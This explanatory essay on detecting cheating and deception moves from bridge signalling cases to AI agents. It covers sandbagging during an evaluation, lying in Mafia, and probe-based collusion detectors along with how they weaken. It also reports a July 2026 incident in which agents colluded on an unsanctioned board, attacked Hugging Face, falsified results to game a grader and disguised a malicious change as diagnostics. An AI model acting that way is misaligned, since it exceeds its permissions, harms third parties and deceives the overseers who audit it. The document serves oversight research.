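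This isn't possible when the suspicion itself comes from the data. In 2015, the top-ranked pair Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes faced accusations of signalling by how they placed their opening leads. A vertical card supposedly meant that the leader held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and a horizontal card meant that he didn't. Of 85 leads, 83 fitted the alleged code. Boonstra and Meester compare a pair who follow the code 90% of the time with one whose card placement has nothing to do with their cards. They report a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10^19. Their formula and counts give about ten times that, but either figure overwhelmingly favours the code.

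Some experts objected that the accusers had found the code in the same deals they used as evidence. Boonstra and Meester reply that the auditor can correct for this by lowering the starting odds. If a cheating pair could have chosen any of a million useful codes, the auditor divides the starting odds for this particular code by a million, and the ratio still outweighs them. The correction matters more when the evidence is weaker. If the auditor in the 40-decision example had picked the method that fitted from ten equally plausible ways to cheat, its probability would fall from 69% to 18%.

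The Court of Arbitration for Sport found in favour of Fantoni and Nunes in 2018 because it did not consider the statistical evidence conclusive enough. A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so even a very large one can't rule out a third that nobody has modelled.

Investigators who test a suspected code on new hands don't have to guess how many codes were possible. At the 2013 world senior championships, an American player noted when a German pair coughed, and his captain worked out a code from the notes. Officials then had the pair's coughs recorded at another tournament, where all 19 recorded hands fitted the code. The World Bridge Federation banned the two from playing together for life.

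Skill is harder to account for because it changes the model of honest play. Suppose the player with 32 correct choices is an expert who would get 65% right without cheating, instead of 50%. The likelihood ratio drops from 2,200 to about 9, and the probability of cheating to less than 1%. Official rankings may not provide the right percentage, as Yan notes that the ACBL's masterpoints partly measure how long and how often someone has played. It is usually safer to follow Zeckhauser's suggestion and compare players with their own results in situations where hidden information wouldn't help.

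An unusual style needs a similar check. If South often bids two spades with only three spades, the auditor should also look at the deals in which North had few spades. An eccentric bidder will still make the bid on those deals and get poor results, while a cheat will tend to avoid it.

Yan's ideal comparison is between a player's actual decisions and those the same player would have made without the hidden information. For a person, nobody can observe the second set. With an AI agent, an auditor can come close by removing the suspected source of information and running the agent many times from the same points in the game. The replays must use the same model, instructions and memory, and they can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

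## Groups of AI agents: lies, hidden channels and collusion

Suppose a company uses AI agents to buy supplies. Agent A incorrectly reports that a supplier passed its safety audit. Agent B offers another supplier exactly the lowest price that supplier would have accepted, which the supplier had kept secret. Agents A and C both urge the company to ignore a critical report. Anyone monitoring these agents would want to know whether A believed what it said, whether B had seen the secret price, and whether A and C were following a plan they hadn't disclosed.

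The answers depend on what each agent knew, which their actions alone don't show. A may have misread the audit, B may have guessed well, and A and C may have found the same flaw in the report.

### Telling a deception from a mistake

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition that Ward and others had developed. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if:

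- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
- S does not believe the claim.

In this definition, belief and intention are patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about, so that it would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

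In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 90% and knows its own strength. It defends or retreats, and a target that sees this decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target would attack only if the signaller retreated.

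A weak signaller that defends is deceiving the target. The signaller knows it is weak, while the target acts as if the signaller were strong and would have attacked had it known otherwise. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points instead of 2, so it defends to prevent the attack.

Now suppose a weak signaller has received a faulty report saying it is strong. It defends, and the target reaches the same false conclusion. But the signaller believes it too, and would defend even if no attack were possible, so this is a mistake. The action and the outcome are the same in both cases, so a monitor has to know what the signaller had read to tell them apart.

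Belief in this sense differs from a belief state. Since weak and strong signallers both defend, the target learns nothing about strength from a defence, and the correct probability of strength stays at 90%. The definition counts the target as deceived even though it reasons perfectly. It also leaves out a lie that nobody believes, though a monitor should catch that too.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests these conditions in every possible situation of a game, and used it to stop a learning agent from adopting deceptive policies. This worked in two toy games, but they warn that checking every situation may be impossible in larger ones. An auditor of a language-model agent can at least check a few situations. If agent A still reports a pass after the auditor gives it a file that clearly records a failure, a misreading becomes a less likely explanation.

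### When players disagree about the game itself

Poker players disagree about who holds which card, but they agree about the deck, the rules and what counts as winning. An AI agent can be wrong about all of these. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models such errors with influence diagrams, which are graphs of a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what and who sees what. In the paper's version, an incomplete-information influence diagram, each agent has its own diagram of the game and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams.

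They illustrate it with a hypothetical AI system under evaluation. The system has high capabilities with probability 10% and can show or hide them.

| | The real game | The game the AI thinks it is playing |
|---|---|---|
| What the human is testing | Honesty | Capability |
| What the human sees | The AI's true capability and what it shows | Only what the AI shows |
| Human's payoff for deploying the AI | +1 if it was honest, −5 if not | +1 if its capability is low, −5 if high |

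In both games, the human gets 0 for not deploying the system, and the AI gets +1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

In the game the AI thinks it is playing, showing low capability every time works well. The human would learn nothing from it but would still deploy the AI, because deploying would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is better than 0. In the real game, the human sees that a capable system is pretending to be weak and rejects it, so the AI gets −1 instead of the +1 it would have earned by being honest.

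The AI wanted to be deployed but misunderstood the rules of the test. An auditor who assumed that it understood them might conclude that it was trying to avoid deployment. The identification problem from Avalon is harder here because the auditor has to infer what game the agent thought it was playing, as well as its beliefs and goals within that game.

This example can't fit the usual assumption in game theory that all players start from the same probabilities for the possible games and then receive different information. The AI is certain of the wrong game, so any shared starting probabilities would have to give the real game a probability of zero, and the human could never have come to believe in it.

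Foxabbott and colleagues prove that equilibria still exist in finite games of this kind if the players remember everything they have seen and done. But these equilibria can make odd predictions. The human gives no weight to the AI's imaginary game, so in equilibrium the human's policy there can be anything, even random, though the AI has no reason to expect that.

They propose a different solution for agents that reason only a limited number of steps about each other. It starts at the bottom of the chain of beliefs and works upwards. If the AI imagines a human who deploys any system that looks weak, its best reply is to look weak. The real human foresees this and can see the AI's true capability, so they deploy the system only when it is weak. The prediction depends on the policy at the bottom of the chain, which the auditor has to supply.

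### Language models and people in Mafia

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tested whether language models or people are harder to catch lying. They ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia members, and took 28 human games from an existing collection. GPT-4-Turbo, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, then read each transcript without the players' roles and named the two players it thought were the mafia.

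| | Language-model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafia member | 52% | 59% |
| Random guesses would name at least one | 38% | 40% |
| Detector named both | 8% | 13% |
| Random guesses would name both | 2% | 3% |

The detector always flags two players, so every wrong answer is a false alarm. About 70% of the players it flagged in the language-model games were innocent, compared with 64% in the human games.

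Kao and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The percentages come from 198 transcripts, which are 63 games cut off after different days. Even if all 198 were independent, the 6-point difference in the first row would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. By the fourth day the order had reversed, with the detector finding at least one mafia member in 7 of 9 language-model games and 5 of 8 human games.

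The language-model transcripts were also much longer, averaging 269 messages of 110 words each, while the human games averaged 73 messages of 6 words. The mafia may simply be harder to detect in 30,000 words of fluent text than in 430 words of chat. The detector's accuracy also depends on the innocent players. If GPT-4o's innocent players sound evasive, its mafia members will be harder to pick out, even if they lie badly.

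Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia member says as a lie. By the definition above, though, a mafia member who truthfully points out that someone changed their vote isn't lying. The experiment therefore measures how well players hide their role, which is related to lying but not the same.

### Finding an unknown group

In the bridge cases, the auditor usually had a particular pair in mind and could use a likelihood ratio to compare that pair's record with honest play. With a team of AI agents, the auditor may not know which agents are colluding. A team of n agents contains 2^n − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten.

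*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* sets out two ways to handle this. The auditor can calculate a likelihood ratio for every group and take the largest, or take a weighted average:

average ratio = sum, over all groups, of (weight of the group × its likelihood ratio)

Suppose there are four agents and 11 possible groups. If one group has a ratio of 50 and the other ten have a ratio of 1, the largest ratio is 50 and the plain average is about 5.5. If all 11 groups have a ratio of 6, both figures are 6. The first case is far more suspicious under the first method, which uses the largest ratio, but slightly less suspicious under the second, which uses the average. No method is known to be best for every group size and signal strength.

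The researchers tested such methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they built, using four openly available models. They trained probes on the internal activity of agents in 50 committee scenarios, in which some agents had private instructions to work against the group's task. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one player used ordinary table talk to tell another whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot". For each model, the best method of combining the probes' scores reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 collusive sessions even with a few examples from the probes' training data.

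These results are for whichever method turned out best on each task, and no method was best on all of them. An auditor who has to pick one in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

The colluders were also following instructions. In another research group's environment, agents began to collude without being told to, and the transcripts mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The probes transferred only partly to environments like this one. According to the same paper, Das and colleagues later found that the probes still ranked cases well when colluders knew about the monitoring, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

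### Collusion without labelled examples

A trained probe needs examples of collusion, which exist only for tactics someone has anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, looked for signs of collusion without such examples. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words the model is disposed to output. They applied the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each reply in the committee scenarios, then gave the same agents honest instructions for comparison.

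| What the lens showed | With collusion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse | 86 of 100 agents | 33 of 100 |
| Words for remorse | 51 of 100 agents | 3 of 100 |
| One of these concepts shared by a single pair | 35 of 50 runs | 4 of 50 |

Finding any of these words multiplies the odds that an agent is colluding by only 2.6, because a third of honest agents had them too. Finding remorse multiplies the odds by 17, but about half the colluders show none.

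Only the colluders had just read instructions to mislead people, so some of the difference may come from the prompt rather than from a plan, just as a probe in three-card poker can pick up the bet instead of a belief about the card. An intervention in the blackjack games gives stronger evidence that the model uses the information the lens decodes. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the directions for "hot" and "negative" in the receiving player's activity, but not at the position where it gives its answer. The player then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect.

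Their detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. For each concept, it calculates the share of an agent's activity devoted to it, then scores each pair:

sharing between two agents = √(first agent's share × second agent's share)

pair score = sharing within the pair − average sharing between its members and outsiders

If agents A and B each devote 20% of their activity to "conceal" and the other two agents devote none, the pair A and B scores 0.2. If all four devote 20% to it, every pair scores zero. J-PACT sets negative scores to zero, averages each pair's scores over concepts and turns, and uses the highest average as the run's score.

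The table shows the average AUROC over four models. The word-list method scores each agent on a fixed list of words related to collusion. In the "other tasks" column, the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers.

| Detector | Committees | Other tasks | Blackjack signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Word list | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

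J-PACT did no better than chance on the other tasks. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but two honest reviewers naturally share concepts that a developer doesn't. This is a serious limitation because agents in real teams often have different roles. J-PACT also had only one observation of each agent in those tasks, compared with three in the committees.

When J-PACT detected collusion, it correctly divided the four agents into two pairs 99% of the time, but it can't tell which pair is colluding.

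### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared, unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had known and wanted. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

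They worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning agents wrote before acting. They could answer the question about a shared plan fairly directly from the board, because the agents openly discussed their plans, handed out tasks and vetoed proposals. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. The board also showed how agents knew things they hadn't discovered themselves. For instance, one agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget.

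The agents had a false belief about the rules, like the AI in the evaluation example. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for the intended method, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't running such a check. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found another way to produce the right answers, and could apparently have submitted them for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

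Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, based on those agents' reasoning. Each could have several motives. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators say they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and that the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

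All 100 of these agents had joined the attack, so the figures don't show what made an agent join. If agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest wouldn't explain why the others joined. Few agents stayed out and could be compared, since over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

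### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues are most confident about the scale of the incident. They traced 100 random messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of what agents did there.

The investigators are less sure about what the transcripts mean. In at least 96 of them, agents falsified some of the recorded results of their own actions to learn how to fool an imagined grader. Every falsification they found was a small, obvious test, but they can't rule out others that were harder to see. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, so it is better evidence of their motives than it would otherwise be.

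The investigators also depended on AI analysts, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious change labelled as temporary diagnostics. The first analyst didn't clearly say that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the agent might have thought it had the owner's approval. Wijk and colleagues call the behaviour straightforwardly deceptive. They found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, but acknowledge that their searches could have missed stronger ones, or that the analysts could have misled them.

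### What a game provides and the incident did not

Everyone can read the rules of a game. OpenAI can record the prompts, permissions and scoring code that applied to each agent, but to work out what the agents thought the rules were, an auditor also needs to know what they read. For example, a log showing that an agent had opened the benchmark's paper would help explain why it feared a check that didn't exist.

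In a poker hand, the auditor also knows exactly which cards and bets each player saw. Better logging could give auditors nearly the same knowledge about AI agents. The transcripts from July had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Resets had erased parts of the record, and some messages travelled through other channels. Agents could also post under each other's names, and one did so by accident. A log that the agents can't alter, with the time, author and readers of every message, would fix most of these problems. It would still miss messages sent through any channel that nobody knew about.

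After an incident, an auditor can check whether an agent's statement was true, but no record contains the agent's real motive, unlike in a card game, where the hidden cards can be turned over at the end. The agent's written reasoning is evidence of its motive, but it may be incomplete. More complete logs would add to this evidence, but the auditor would still have no known motive to check it against.

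The player model is also less certain than in a game with thousands of earlier hands. OpenAI chose which transcripts to share by searching for use of the board or signs of the intrusion, so the investigators had no good sample of how the tens of thousands of other agents behaved. Keeping those agents' transcripts would give an auditor a baseline for this model on these tasks, but that baseline might not hold for the next model. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which would require records from before the incident.

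Experiments could supply some of the missing answers. An auditor could return an agent to the moment before it joined the attack, tell it that nobody would check its method, and see whether it still joined. The formal definitions of belief and intention call for this kind of "what if" test. It requires a saved copy of the agent's situation and access to the model. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to researchers.
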